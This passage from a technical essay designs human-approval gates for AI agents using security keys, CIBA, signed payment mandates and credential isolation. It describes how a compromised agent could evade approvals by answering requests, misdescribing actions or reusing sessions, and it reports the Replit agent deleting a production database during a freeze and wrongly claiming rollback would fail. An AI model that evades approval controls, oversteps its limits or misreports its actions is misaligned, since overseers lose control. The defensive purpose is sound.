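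A capable agent or an attacker could also send an approval request when the engineer expects to touch her security key for something else. Suppose the agent runs on her laptop, and she uses the same key to log in to her email. The agent, or an attacker's malware, could wait until she starts to log in, then send the key an approval request instead of the login request. She touches the key, the login fails, and she tries again. Many security keys have no screen, so she might never learn that her first touch approved a deletion.

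The check on the web address might not prevent this. W3C explains that the browser supplies the address and the site's name, and that the standard's security depends on the browser and the device working together. Software with full control of the laptop could supply the name of the real approval site.

A company can restore much of the separation by giving the engineer a second security key that she uses only for approvals and keeps in a drawer. An empty port would be as easy to see as the empty slot that Spray and Cooper wanted. She receives only two hardware-confirmed requests a day, so fetching the key would add little work. She would still have to connect it to a computer that the agent doesn't control, because software on a compromised laptop could misuse her touch whenever the key was plugged in.

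### Sending the request to a second device

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies a common standard for out-of-band confirmation, known as CIBA. Its examples include a bank teller checking a customer's identity and a shopper using a phone to authorise a payment at a shop's terminal. In both, someone other than the user may control the device where the request starts, which is also true when an agent makes the request.

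CIBA calls the software that makes the request the client. The client deals with an identity provider, a server that authenticates people and issues tokens:

1. The client sends a request directly to the provider. It proves its own identity, names the user and lists the permissions it wants.
2. The provider checks the request and immediately returns a random identifier for it, with an expiry time. In the standard's example, the request expires after two minutes.
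3. The provider contacts the user on a second device, often a smartphone. She authenticates herself and approves or denies the request.
4. The client gets the result by asking the provider at intervals, by waiting for a notification that it is ready, or by having the provider send it.
5. If the user approved, the client receives an access token and an ID token, which describes who authenticated. It may also receive a refresh token. If she denied the request or did not answer in time, it receives no tokens.

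Under the standard, silence therefore never counts as approval. But the software that requests approval also receives the result. In Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, the agent sends the request, receives the decision and then executes the action. An agent that holds the access token may be able to use it more than once before the token expires. A refresh token is worse, because it lets the client obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, which is a form of pre-storage. For a single serious action, the provider should not issue a refresh token, and the result should go to the gate.

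CIBA lets the provider decide much of what the approver sees. The client may include a binding message, a short text that both devices display so that the user can tell both are part of the same transaction. The standard's example is "W4SCT". A matching code helps the engineer connect the two screens but does not describe what she is approving.

Some designs put more information in this message. A profile of CIBA from ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity service, requires the message when a user is asked to share identity details, and the message must state the purpose in readable words. Auth0's sample code uses the message to ask the user about a particular tool call. However, the client writes the message, so a compromised agent acting as the client could describe the action falsely.

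CIBA also lets the provider choose how the user proves who she is, though Fernandez and colleagues allow the client to ask for a particular method. One approval may therefore involve a security key and a PIN, and another only a tap on a phone notification. The ID token can include the method the provider used, and the gate should check this before it releases a serious action.

### The IBM, Auth0 and Yubico design

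In March 2026, IBM, Auth0 and Yubico, which makes security keys called YubiKeys, announced a design that combines the two technologies. Naveen Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, describes it in a post he co-wrote for Yubico's website. IBM's watsonx agents propose actions, and a policy engine decides which ones need further approval. Routine actions go ahead without it. For a risky action, Auth0 uses CIBA to send the responsible person a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". That person can approve or reject the request, and must also tap a YubiKey for the most serious actions.

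According to Kaul, the tap ensures that the approver is physically present, that nobody can replay or remotely manipulate the authorisation, and that the approval is tied to a specific verified identity. He says the design provides non-repudiation, or clear proof that a particular person authorised the action. These are vendors' claims, and Biometric Update's *AI agent identity and next‑gen enterprise authentication prominent at RSAC 2026* also attributes them to the companies. Neither account describes an independent test.

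The claim about physical presence is the best supported, if the system accepts only genuine hardware. Somebody has to touch the YubiKey, which a remote attacker can't do. The claim about replay holds for the signature, but an access token issued after the approval might still work several times. A remote attacker might also manipulate the authorisation by changing what the approver sees before she taps.

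A tap shows only user presence, so to support the claim about identity, the system would also have to require a PIN or fingerprint. Even then, W3C's caveat about shared devices would apply. Non-repudiation is the weakest claim. Kaul doesn't explain how the design connects the text about $500,000 to the signature, so an approver could honestly say that she tapped the key for a different transfer.

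Yubico announced a related design with Delinea, a company that sells access-control software. A person uses a YubiKey to sign a token before a sensitive action proceeds, and Delinea's software enforces the decision, according to *Yubico & Delinea link AI actions to human approval* (Mitchell, 2026). Albert Biketi, Yubico's chief product and technology officer, calls hardware evidence without enforcement "a signature with no enforcement point". He is promoting a product that combines the two, but he is right, because a security key gives no protection if a database accepts the agent's command without checking for a signature.

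### When a second device is not a separate channel

Auth0 says that even a compromised agent can't execute sensitive actions without explicit human approval. This is true only if the agent has no other way to perform the action and can't answer the approval request itself. The same article says that the request may arrive by push notification, email or text message, and on a smartphone, tablet or desktop computer. Some of these channels may be within the agent's reach:

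- If the agent manages the engineer's email, it can open an approval link sent to her inbox.
- If her phone copies text messages to her laptop, an agent on the laptop can read a code sent by text.
- If the approval app runs on the same computer as the agent, the agent may be able to click "approve".

A phone is not necessarily separate either. Suppose the company lets the agent operate the engineer's phone to test a mobile app. The agent generates screen taps through the phone's operating system, and the approval app may not be able to distinguish them from finger taps. The agent can then still answer the approval request, even though it was sent to a second device over a different network.

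The touch sensor on a security key is part of the device that holds the secret signing key, so software on a phone or laptop can request a touch but can't produce one. A phone's fingerprint sensor can give similar protection if the phone's secure hardware checks the fingerprint and uses the signing key only after a match. A PIN typed on the screen is weaker, since an agent that has seen the PIN could enter it.

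A designer can judge whether a channel is separate by assuming that the agent controls every computer it runs on and every account it can access, then asking whether the agent could approve a request, change what the approver sees, or register a new approval device. If it could approve a request or register a device, an approval is no longer evidence that a person acted. If it could only change the display, a person would still have to act, but she might approve something other than what she read.

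The engineer could meet this test by reading the request on a phone that the agent can't access and holding a security key against the phone. The W3C standard supports security keys that connect by near-field communication, the short-range radio used for contactless payments. The key would never connect to the laptop, and the phone would provide the screen that the key lacks.

### Approval by exhaustion

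An attacker can also send requests over a separate channel until the person gives in. In September 2022, an attacker obtained an Uber contractor's password and repeatedly tried to log in to the contractor's account, which sent the contractor an approval request each time. According to Uber, these requests blocked the attacker at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker got in even though a real person had given the approval on a separate device.

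Repeated requests can turn a small chance of error into a large one. If an approver has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each request, and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is about 10% after ten requests and 63% after 100. In practice the requests are not independent, and a tired or irritated approver may become more likely to accept. Unlike a strong link, a system that sends unlimited requests lets an attacker keep trying for as long as the approver tolerates them.

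Number matching is the usual defense against mistaken approvals. The login screen displays a number, often two digits long, and the user has to enter it on her phone. Someone who did not start the login can't see the number, so she can't approve the login with a careless tap. A random guess at a two-digit number would be right one time in 100.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended number matching in October 2022 as an interim measure for organisations that could not yet adopt phishing-resistant methods such as security keys. The recommendation is based on expert judgement, not on a measurement of how many attacks number matching prevents. Number matching should work well against accidental taps, but much less well against an attacker who phones the user, pretends to be from the IT department and tells her the number to enter.

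Number matching also loses some of its value with AI agents. A person who is not logging in has good reason to be suspicious of a login request. But an agent works while the engineer is doing other things, so nearly all its requests are unexpected and a malicious one doesn't stand out. If the agent's chat window displays the number, she can copy it to her phone without looking at anything else. It would be better to show the number on the gate's own page, next to the details of the action and on a device the agent doesn't control, so that she has to open the page before she can approve.

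CIBA has an optional defence against unwanted requests called a user code, a secret that the user must give the client before it can send a request to her phone. Fernandez and colleagues forbid the client to store the code, so the client must ask for it each time. That works for a shopper standing at a terminal. An agent working overnight would have to interrupt the engineer to ask for the code, which is supposed to prevent such interruptions. If the agent stored the code to avoid this, it would break the standard.

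Limiting requests at the gate is more practical. The gate could show the engineer one request at a time, refuse to resend a denied action until a person reopens it, and alert a colleague after three denials in an hour. It should apply these limits separately to each agent and each kind of action, so that a flood of requests doesn't block an urgent repair. Uber's attacker could try again after a denial, but with these limits each denial would make the next attempt harder.

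## Tying the approval to one exact action

A unique signal has only one meaning because the strong link does only one job. The crew therefore needs no screen explaining what the signal will do, and the pattern can be the same every time. An engineer, however, might touch her security key to log in to a website, approve the deletion of a database or release a payment. The touch is the same in each case, so the data that the key signs has to identify the action.

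A company can copy the warhead's arrangement for a few actions. If the gate accepts one key only for shutting down one server, that key also has a single meaning, so the engineer knows what her touch will do without a description. This doesn't work for payments, because she would need a different key for every combination of amount and payee.

### Why a login touch approves nothing in particular

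A login signature covers a random challenge and the site's address, but nothing the engineer does afterwards. The site then opens a session, and if an agent works inside it, every deletion the agent requests relies on that same login.

Requiring a new touch before each risky action isn't enough if the key still signs only a random number. The only link between the engineer's touch and the deletion of "orders_old" would then be the gate's record of which number belonged to which action. If a bug attached the number to a different deletion, the signature would still be valid, and an auditor couldn't tell from it which database the engineer had approved for deletion.

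### One payment, from request to execution

Suppose the cost-cutting agent wants to pay a hosting company $4,800 for a year's capacity. The gate first writes the request in one fixed form:

`{"action":"pay","amount":"4800.00","currency":"USD","expires":"2026-12-01T14:10:00Z","nonce":"c81f09e2b7a44d5360fe9a1c7d28b3e5","payee":"30418827"}`

The payee is an account number. The nonce is the gate's fresh challenge, and the request expires ten minutes after the gate creates it. The approval then works like this:

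1. The gate calculates a hash of the whole line. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 256 bits long however long the request is.
2. The engineer reads the request and touches her device, which signs the hash.
3. When the payment is about to go out, the gate calculates the hash again from the request it is going to execute. It uses the engineer's public key to check that the signature matches this hash.
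4. The gate checks that the request has not expired and that nobody has used the nonce. It marks the nonce as used and sends the payment.

If somebody changes one digit of the request after the engineer approves it, making the amount $9,800, about half the bits of the hash change, so the signature no longer matches and the gate refuses the payment. An attacker would have to find another useful request with the same hash, which would take about 10⁷⁷ guesses.

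The gate has to recalculate the hash itself in step 3. If it accepted a hash that the agent sent with the payment, the agent could send the approved hash alongside a different amount.

The fixed form matters because a hash depends on every character. "4800", "4800.00" and "4,800.00" are the same amount to a person, but each gives a different hash, so two programs that wrote the amount differently would reject genuine approvals. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for purchases by AI agents, therefore requires software to put data into one fixed form before signing it.

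A strict form also prevents two programs from reading the same request differently. If a request contained two amounts, $48 and $4,800, the approval screen might show the first while the payment software used the second. The signature would still be valid because nobody had changed the request after it was signed. The gate should reject any request with a repeated, missing or unknown field.

This procedure stops several kinds of misuse, but not a false description on the approver's screen:

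| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the amount or payee after approval | The signature doesn't match |
| Someone presents the same approval again | The gate has already marked the nonce as used |
| Someone presents an unused approval the next day | The request has expired |
| Someone gives an old approval a new nonce or expiry time | The signature doesn't match |
| The screen shows $48 while the device signs a request for $4,800 | Every check succeeds |

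### Replay and late changes

A nonce prevents replay only if the gate checks it and marks it as used in a single step, in a record shared by all the gate's servers. Suppose the company runs the gate on two servers, and the agent sends the same approval to both at almost the same moment. If checking and marking are separate steps, both servers may accept the nonce before either marks it as used, and the company pays twice.

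A lost connection can also cause a double payment. If the gate sends a payment instruction and gets no reply, it can't determine whether the bank received it. If the gate tries again under the same approval, the bank may treat the retry as a second payment. The gate can include the nonce in its instruction so that a bank that supports such references can recognise the repeat.

The content of an action can also change while its description stays the same. If the engineer approves "pay invoice 8812", someone could edit the invoice before the gate pays it. If she approves "run cleanup script", the agent could rewrite the script. Her signature would still be valid in both cases because the words she signed are unchanged. The request should contain the amount, or a hash of the script, so that any edit invalidates the approval. For a deletion, it should contain the database's permanent identifier,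 because someone could give the name "orders_old" to another database.

Some relevant facts are not in the request. The engineer might approve deleting "orders_old" because nobody has used it for three months, and an auditor might open it five minutes later. The approval could state that the database must still be unused, and the gate could check just before the deletion that no one has read it since she approved. A short expiry time also leaves less time for such changes, but the engineer will get more repeated requests when she is slow to answer.

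### YubiKey 5.8 and its signing extension

An ordinary security key signs in a login format that includes its user presence and user verification flags. On 21 July 2026, Yubico released YubiKey 5.8, which includes a preview of a signing extension for uses other than logins (Yubico, 2026). According to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*, the key signs exactly the bytes that software sends it, and any program that can check a common type of signature can verify the result. The user touches the key once to set up signing and again for every signature.

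According to Yubico's technical manual, *5.8 Firmware Specifics*, the extension uses a separate credential that doesn't work for normal logins. A website asking for a login therefore can't obtain a signature that the gate would accept as an approval.

The extension is not ready to be used in a working approval path. According to the manual, it is likely to change before the specifications are final, and the developer page warns against using it in production. Delitz (*Passkey Signing*, 2026) reported in September that no stable browser supported it, so developers had to use Yubico's software kits.

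At Yubico's hackathon for the new firmware, several teams used it to control AI agents. According to Yubico's *Code and connections*, the projects ActionSeal and SpendGuard hashed the payee, amount, action and nonce, and showed that the signature check failed if anyone altered a single byte after approval. Any sound signature scheme should give this result, so the demonstrations are evidence that the code worked, not that the approvers understood the requests. One developer said that such a signature "asserts this key approved these exact canonical bytes". This is accurate, but the person holding the key may have thought they were approving something else.

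A YubiKey has no screen to show what it signs, and even a key with a screen couldn't turn a hash back into "$4,800 to account 30418827". The engineer has to trust the computer or phone that displays the request.

The plain format has another drawback for AI approvals. According to Yubico, the verifier receives the document, the signature and a public key. The flags are not part of the signed data, so the gate can't determine from the signature whether the engineer touched the key or entered a PIN. It would have to confirm at registration that the signing key is inside genuine hardware that always requires these acts.

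A company can tie approvals to actions without the extension. Thales, a security vendor, documents a method that works with existing passkeys. Its server derives the login-style challenge from the transaction details and a random nonce, so the signature depends on those details. The signature still covers the device's flags.

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft standard for online payments, criticises banks' use of the challenge for this purpose. It objects that the challenge is meant only to prevent replay, that each bank would have to invent its own format, and that nothing requires the browser to show the user the details. The first two objections matter less to a company that controls its own gate and includes a fresh nonce in every request. The third applies to Thales's method, which leaves the display to the application. For now, deriving the challenge from the request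 still seems better than relying on an unfinished extension.

### Blind signing and the Bybit theft

Blind signing means approving data that the approver cannot read or check on a trustworthy display. It contributed to one of the largest thefts on record. On or about 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

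The money was in a cold wallet, which keeps cryptocurrency offline, and moving it required at least three people to sign, according to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. Bybit's staff were transferring funds to another of the company's wallets, which The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* calls a relatively benign operation. The signers reviewed what looked like this transfer, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the cold wallet.

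Investigators traced the false display to Safe, which supplied the wallet software. DL News reported that two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, found no sign that the attackers had compromised Bybit's own systems. Bybit had hired both firms, but their findings are more credible because Safe confirmed them, even though they placed the fault in Safe's own systems.

Accounts differ on how much responsibility the signers bear. Bybit described them as totally deceived. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they signed blindly, without verifying the full details on the hardware device that held the signing key. Both descriptions may be fair, since the main screen showed false information, but someone who checked the device and could interpret its display might have noticed the difference.

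Bybit's approvers relied on Safe's software to show them what they were signing, so that software was part of the approval path. Whose systems the attackers entered therefore matters little to someone designing such a path. The signatures were genuine and matched the transaction exactly, so binding them more tightly to the data would not have helped.

Requiring several signers also gave less protection than it appeared to. If three people check independently and each has a 10% chance of missing a suspicious detail, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if they all read the same false page, the detail isn't there for any of them to notice. A second approver adds much more protection if she reads the request through different software.

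### Displays that an agent or website cannot alter

The most direct remedy is a device with its own screen. The gate sends it the full request instead of a hash. The device displays the payee and amount, waits for the engineer to press a button, and then calculates and signs the hash itself. Malware on her laptop could send the device a false request, but the device would display that same request before signing it.

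The device has to parse the request to display it usefully. It can show a payee and an amount on two lines, but a change to a company's network settings may run to hundreds of lines. If the device shows only a hash or a string of code, the engineer can't tell what she is signing. A device that rejects any format it can't translate into readable text would be safer. The company could then add support for the few actions that need the strictest approval.

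European specifications for digital identity wallets apply the same principle to phones. According to *Payment Authorisation in EUDI Wallets*, a paper from the wallet company iGrant.io, the data on the consent screen must be cryptographically identical to the data the user signs. The specification covers sensitive account actions as well as payments. The matching requirement protects against a dishonest merchant, but the user still has to trust the wallet software and the phone.

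In Secure Payment Confirmation, the merchant's page supplies the payee and amount, but the browser displays them in a confirmation window that a malicious website can't bypass. The user confirms the payment, then proves her identity with a PIN or biometric. Her device signs data that includes the payee, the total and the payment card. The bank checks that each of these matches what the browser should have displayed, so it can refuse the payment if a website showed one payee and tried to pay another.

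This design is only as trustworthy as the browser. W3C defines a test mode in which the browser acts as if the user had seen the details and accepted them. The browser is supposed to check first that it is running under automated control, and a genuine device would still ask for verification. Even so, the engineer shouldn't approve payments in a browser that the agent operates.

The standard has other limits for AI approvals. Its signed fields describe a payment and include none for a database or a script. The July 2026 draft also accepts only credentials built into the user's own computer or phone. Yubico lists Secure Payment Confirmation among the features of YubiKey 5.8, but the standard's steps will have to change before external keys can fully use it.

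European law calls its version of this requirement dynamic linking. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the relevant chapter of the EU's payment regulation, requires banks and other payment companies to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. The company must also protect the information the payer sees, which is the protection that failed at Bybit.

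The regulation doesn't specify a technical method. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the payer's device does not have to calculate the code. A bank may therefore calculate it on a server, but the evidence of what the payer agreed to then depends more on the bank's own systems.

Approving many payments at once weakens the link between the approval and each payment. For a batch, the regulation requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the payees. According to a question submitted to the EBA, one batch may contain thousands of account numbers, far more than anyone will read. The wording also appears to let someone swap the amounts owed to two payees, such as $100 for a cleaner and $10,000 for a builder, because the total and the payees would stay the same. A hash of the full list of payees and amounts would prevent this, and a company that lets an engineer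 approve an agent's whole plan should hash every step in the same way.

### Signed mandates for purchases by agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies these methods to AI agents that shop. It centres on the mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised. The first version had separate mandates for the user's request, the final basket and the payment, as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes. Version 0.2 has two. A checkout mandate authorises the purchase of particular items, and a payment mandate authorises payment for them.

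AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a statement of its contents and price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary deterministic code, without a language model.
3. The trusted surface displays the purchase, verifies the user and signs both mandates. Each includes a hash of the merchant's statement.
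4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the current basket.

If the merchant raises the price after the user approves, the new statement has a different hash and the old mandate doesn't match it. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, confirms that a payment mandate fails verification when applied to another checkout. The protocol therefore provides good evidence that the purchase matches what somebody signed.

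AP2's evidence about who signed is less consistent, because the trusted surface can use either the user's own key or a key belonging to the agent's provider. A signature made with the provider's key shows that the provider vouches for the user's consent. A merchant may trust a large provider, but anyone who needs proof of a human act should insist on the user's key, held in a device that must be touched to sign.

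AP2 also lets an agent buy things while the user is away. Google's example is buying tickets in limited supply the moment they go on sale. The user signs "open" mandates in advance, which set limits such as a budget and name the public key of the agent that may use them. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the final, "closed" mandates with its own key, and the merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase is within the user's limits.

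The user's signature now covers the limits but not the purchase. If she authorises a flight to Lisbon for up to $300, the agent could buy a $299 ticket with two changes and a 4 a.m. departure, and every check would pass. An open mandate is a standing grant with the weaknesses described earlier, although the named key stops another agent from using a stolen copy.

Repeated use is a particular danger because an agent that could use the same $300 mandate ten times could spend $3,000. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting a mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, and it recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task. But the ban on reuse works only if the agent obeys it, and AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker.

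*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) examines this kind of replay and the use of mandates outside their intended context. It notes that AP2 mandates have signatures, key binding and expiry times, but agents use them outside any continuous user session. The payment token issuer should therefore keep its own record of each open mandate and refuse to honour it twice.

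Purchases that an agent makes in the user's absence may also conflict with dynamic linking. At an April 2026 meeting recorded in W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026), Nick Telford-Reed argued that agents can't both pay autonomously and comply with the EU rule, because the payer must have explicit information about the merchant and amount when she authenticates. An open mandate may give her only a budget. Another participant, Jean-Luc di Manno, expected agents to keep a human in the loop in the short term.

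The meeting also considered agents that ask for approval through Secure Payment Confirmation. John Bradley of Yubico warned that an agent could lie about which merchant it was getting authorisation for. He suggested having the user sign a statement naming the merchant, the agent and the amount. He also saw a difficulty if the user confirms before the agent has chosen a merchant, since the statement can't yet name one.

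These standards are still developing. The FIDO Alliance is using AP2 and a related Mastercard framework, Verifiable Intent, as the starting point for its own specifications.

According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, a merchant or payment company that can't tell whether a purchase meets the user's limits can return an "unresolved constraint" error, and the user then approves the exact purchase herself. The database company could do the same with its standing grants. If a grant let the agent delete temporary databases but the gate couldn't establish that "orders_old" was temporary, the gate would ask the engineer to approve that one deletion.

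## Keeping approval channels and credentials out of the agent's reach

A signature over one exact deletion protects the database "orders_old" only if nobody can delete it without that signature. If the agent also has a password that allows deletions, it can bypass the approval path. Likewise, the strong link protects a warhead only while arming energy has no other route to the detonators.

The ban on pre-storage therefore covers two secrets in an AI system. One is the engineer's signing key, which the gate relies on as evidence that she approved. The other is the credential used to perform the action, which the database accepts whether or not anyone approved. If a company keeps the signing key in hardware but leaves the database password in the agent's configuration file, the agent can still act on the database without approval.

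### Why an instruction is not a gate

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app when the agent deleted the app's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that a "code and action freeze" was in force and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. It also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports eleven warnings in capital letters and the loss of 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies.

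A twelfth warning would probably not have helped, because an instruction is text that the model reads along with the rest of its input, and it only makes some outputs more likely than others. The database never receives the instruction and checks only whether a command arrives with a valid credential. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the production database during development because testing and the live app shared one database, which Lemkin's team had not expected. The team also found no way to enforce a freeze on the platform, so the freeze was only an instruction to the agent.

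When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had "panicked". That explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told him that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data himself.

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of the development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read production data through a read-only copy but cannot modify the production database. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database reach production only when the user publishes the app and approves them. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data. Other software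 enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the agent following an instruction.

The protection covers only databases that Replit manages. A user can connect an app to another database by adding its connection string, which normally includes a password, to the project's stored secrets. Replit suggests asking the agent to check those secrets for such connections, so a user who stores a production password there may give the agent the kind of access that Replit took away.

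Instructions are still useful because they can reduce the number of bad requests that reach the gate. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules alongside hard constraints that agents cannot override.

### Six things to keep from the agent

In 2026, agents at AI laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic reached systems they were not authorised to use. Commenting on an agent incident that August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed poorly enforced boundaries and weak security controls among the conditions that make unsafe actions more likely. A designer should therefore check what the agent's account can do, rather than rely on what people intended it to do.

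| What the agent must not control | Protective design | Sign that the protection is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The credential that performs the action | Only the gate can obtain it | The agent's account can delete a test database without an approval |
| The gate and its rules | The gate runs under a separate account, and a person must approve rule changes | The agent can edit the rules or install software on the gate's server |
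| The choice of approver | The gate looks up the approver in a list that people maintain | The agent's request names the approver |
| The approver's device | The agent has no access to the device, its accounts or the registration process | The agent can open approval messages or register a new key |
| The text that describes the request | A separate service writes it from the actual parameters | The approval screen shows only the agent's summary |
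| The record of what was approved | The gate writes to a store that the agent can't change | The only log is in a folder that the agent can edit |

The credential matters most, because an agent that holds it doesn't need to interfere with anything else in the table.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises that designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and that agents should not be able to modify their own privileges. An agent without permission to edit the gate's rules might still be able to change them indirectly, by installing software on the server where the gate runs. The gate therefore needs its own account and its own administrators.

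An agent that can choose its approver may misuse that choice even if it isn't hostile. If one manager usually approves within seconds, an agent trying to finish a task may send him every request. In the CIBA standard, the client names the user who will be asked, so the gate should act as the client rather than the agent. AWS recommends passing a request to a second reviewer when the first is unavailable. People should choose that substitute in advance too.

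Replacing a lost device needs as much protection as registering the first one. If a link sent to the engineer's email address is enough to replace a lost security key, an agent that manages her email effectively controls her approvals.

The user confirmation feature in Amazon Bedrock Agents pauses the agent and returns the function's name and parameter values to the customer's application, which can show them to a person. These are the values that will take effect, however the agent describes them. AWS also recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning. That could help the engineer notice a misunderstanding, but a manipulated agent would use the same text to persuade her. The screen should present the reasoning as the agent's claim and keep it separate from facts from other systems.

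Those facts also need a source that the agent can't change. In the earlier example, the cost-cutting agent could add labels to databases under a standing grant. If the description service took the owner or importance of "orders_old" from the database's labels, the agent could write part of the description and perhaps choose the approver.

Logs need protection even from an agent that is following orders. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent that installs software updates has broad permission to write files. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the employee isn't authorized to make such requests. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it.

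The record should also include the full request and the engineer's signature, not just the word "approved", so that an auditor can check what she signed without relying on the agent's account.

### One sound layout

The following layout puts these protections together for the deletion of "orders_old":

1. The agent sends a proposal containing the action and the database's permanent identifier. Its own credential lets it read usage figures and submit proposals, but not delete anything.
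2. A separate description service looks up the identifier in an inventory that the agent can't edit. It writes a description such as "Permanently delete orders_old, 212 GB, owned by Finance, last read 94 days ago, no backup". It also puts the request into the fixed form for signing and finds the approver.
3. The engineer reads the description on a phone that the agent can't reach. If she agrees, she signs the request with her security key.
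4. The gate in front of the database checks her signature, the expiry time and the nonce, as described earlier. It takes her public key from a register that the agent can't edit.
5. The gate obtains a credential that can delete only this database and expires after five minutes. It performs the deletion and discards the credential.
6. The gate records the request, the signature and the result. It tells the agent only whether the deletion succeeded.

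Most databases can't check the engineer's signature themselves, so the company has to make the gate the only way to delete data. It does this by removing delete permission from every other account, including shared administrator logins and accounts used by old scripts. If one of those accounts keeps the permission, the agent may find its credential and be able to bypass the gate.

The credential in step 5 follows the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to issue credentials for privileged actions only when needed, and to limit them to the exact resource, operation and time. A permanent deletion password works on every database for all 1,440 minutes of the day. With two approved deletions a day, five-minute credentials are valid for at most ten minutes in total, and each works on only one database. The gate issues each credential after the engineer approves the deletion, so a slow answer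 doesn't use up any of its five minutes.

Some parts of this layout need more trust than others. A compromised agent can submit false or unnecessary proposals. A compromised description service could do more harm, because it could mislead the engineer into signing, although it couldn't sign for her. A compromised gate could delete databases without her signature. Some component must be able to delete databases, and the layout gives that power to the gate, a small program with fixed rules that is much easier to examine than an AI model.

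Other designs divide the work in similar ways. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's concept paper on agent identity, proposes running an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in separate containers, which are isolated environments for running software, and including a step in which a person gives informed consent. Ledger, which makes hardware devices for signing cryptocurrency transactions, offers a product in which the agent prepares a structured request and the user later approves or rejects it on the device. Ledger designed it so that the agent doesn't need access to the user's private keys.

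AWS documents a pattern that is easier to build but requires more trust. A workflow pauses and sends a token to an approval application. After the reviewer decides, the application uses the token and its own credentials to continue or stop the workflow. The reviewer never has to handle those credentials, but the workflow relies on the application to report her decision accurately. Anyone who controlled the application could approve any request. This seems acceptable for ordinary approvals, such as resizing a server, but for permanent deletions the gate should check the engineer's own signature.

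A small company may not need to build a gate. The agent could list the databases it recommends deleting, and the engineer could delete them herself from a computer the agent can't use. This takes little effort for two deletions a day, and the agent never has access to a deletion credential. It works less well when there are many actions or when each has complicated parameters, because she will make copying mistakes.

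### Unlocked once, used for hours

The session that a security-key login opens is also a credential within the agent's reach. Suppose the engineer touches her key at 9 a.m. to open the cloud provider's control panel, and the session lasts eight hours. An agent working in her browser could delete a database at 4:40 p.m., and the provider would see a properly authenticated user and log the deletion under her name.

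Ledger's *Security Key* acknowledges that agents can use a session a person has already opened, though they can't open a new one without the device. Ledger recommends such logins as a simple way to keep a person involved when a company has no approval system of its own. This overstates the person's involvement, because the touch is evidence only that someone was present when the session began. The session is effectively a standing grant for everything the engineer's account can do. Like the buffered intent signal in the bomber, the authorisation stays in the system after the person has supplied it.

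The same problem arises without a login when software checks permissions once and reuses the result. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about these stale "allow" decisions. In its example, an organisation grants broad access at start-up to an agent that handles customer support requests, and an attacker then compromises a scheduling component that the agent uses. Because the agent relies on stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can reach account functions that should have needed a new check for each request. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

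Shorter sessions reduce the exposure but don't remove it. An agent that makes one tool call every two seconds can make 450 calls in a 15-minute session. Two other measures do more:

- The agent should have its own identity, with its own keys and permissions, and should never work inside the engineer's session. The log can then distinguish its actions from hers.
- The gate should require a new signature from the engineer for each serious action, even if she logged in a minute ago.

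The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents supply fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. The proof helps to show which agent is calling, but it is not evidence of human approval, because the agent can produce it alone. The gate needs both the agent's proof and the engineer's signature.

Requiring a touch for every use is safer than requiring one per session, but safety also depends on what the touch releases. Ledger's *OpenPGP* describes encrypting stored secrets, such as passwords, with a Ledger device. In the basic mode, software can decrypt them while the device is connected. A stricter mode requires a tap for each decryption, so a program already running can't read a secret unless the user confirms the decryption.

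However, if the secret is a database password, the program may be able to keep it after one tap and use it until somebody changes it. In the layout above, the engineer's touch releases a signature that is valid only for one deletion.

### Delay, broken automation and shortcuts

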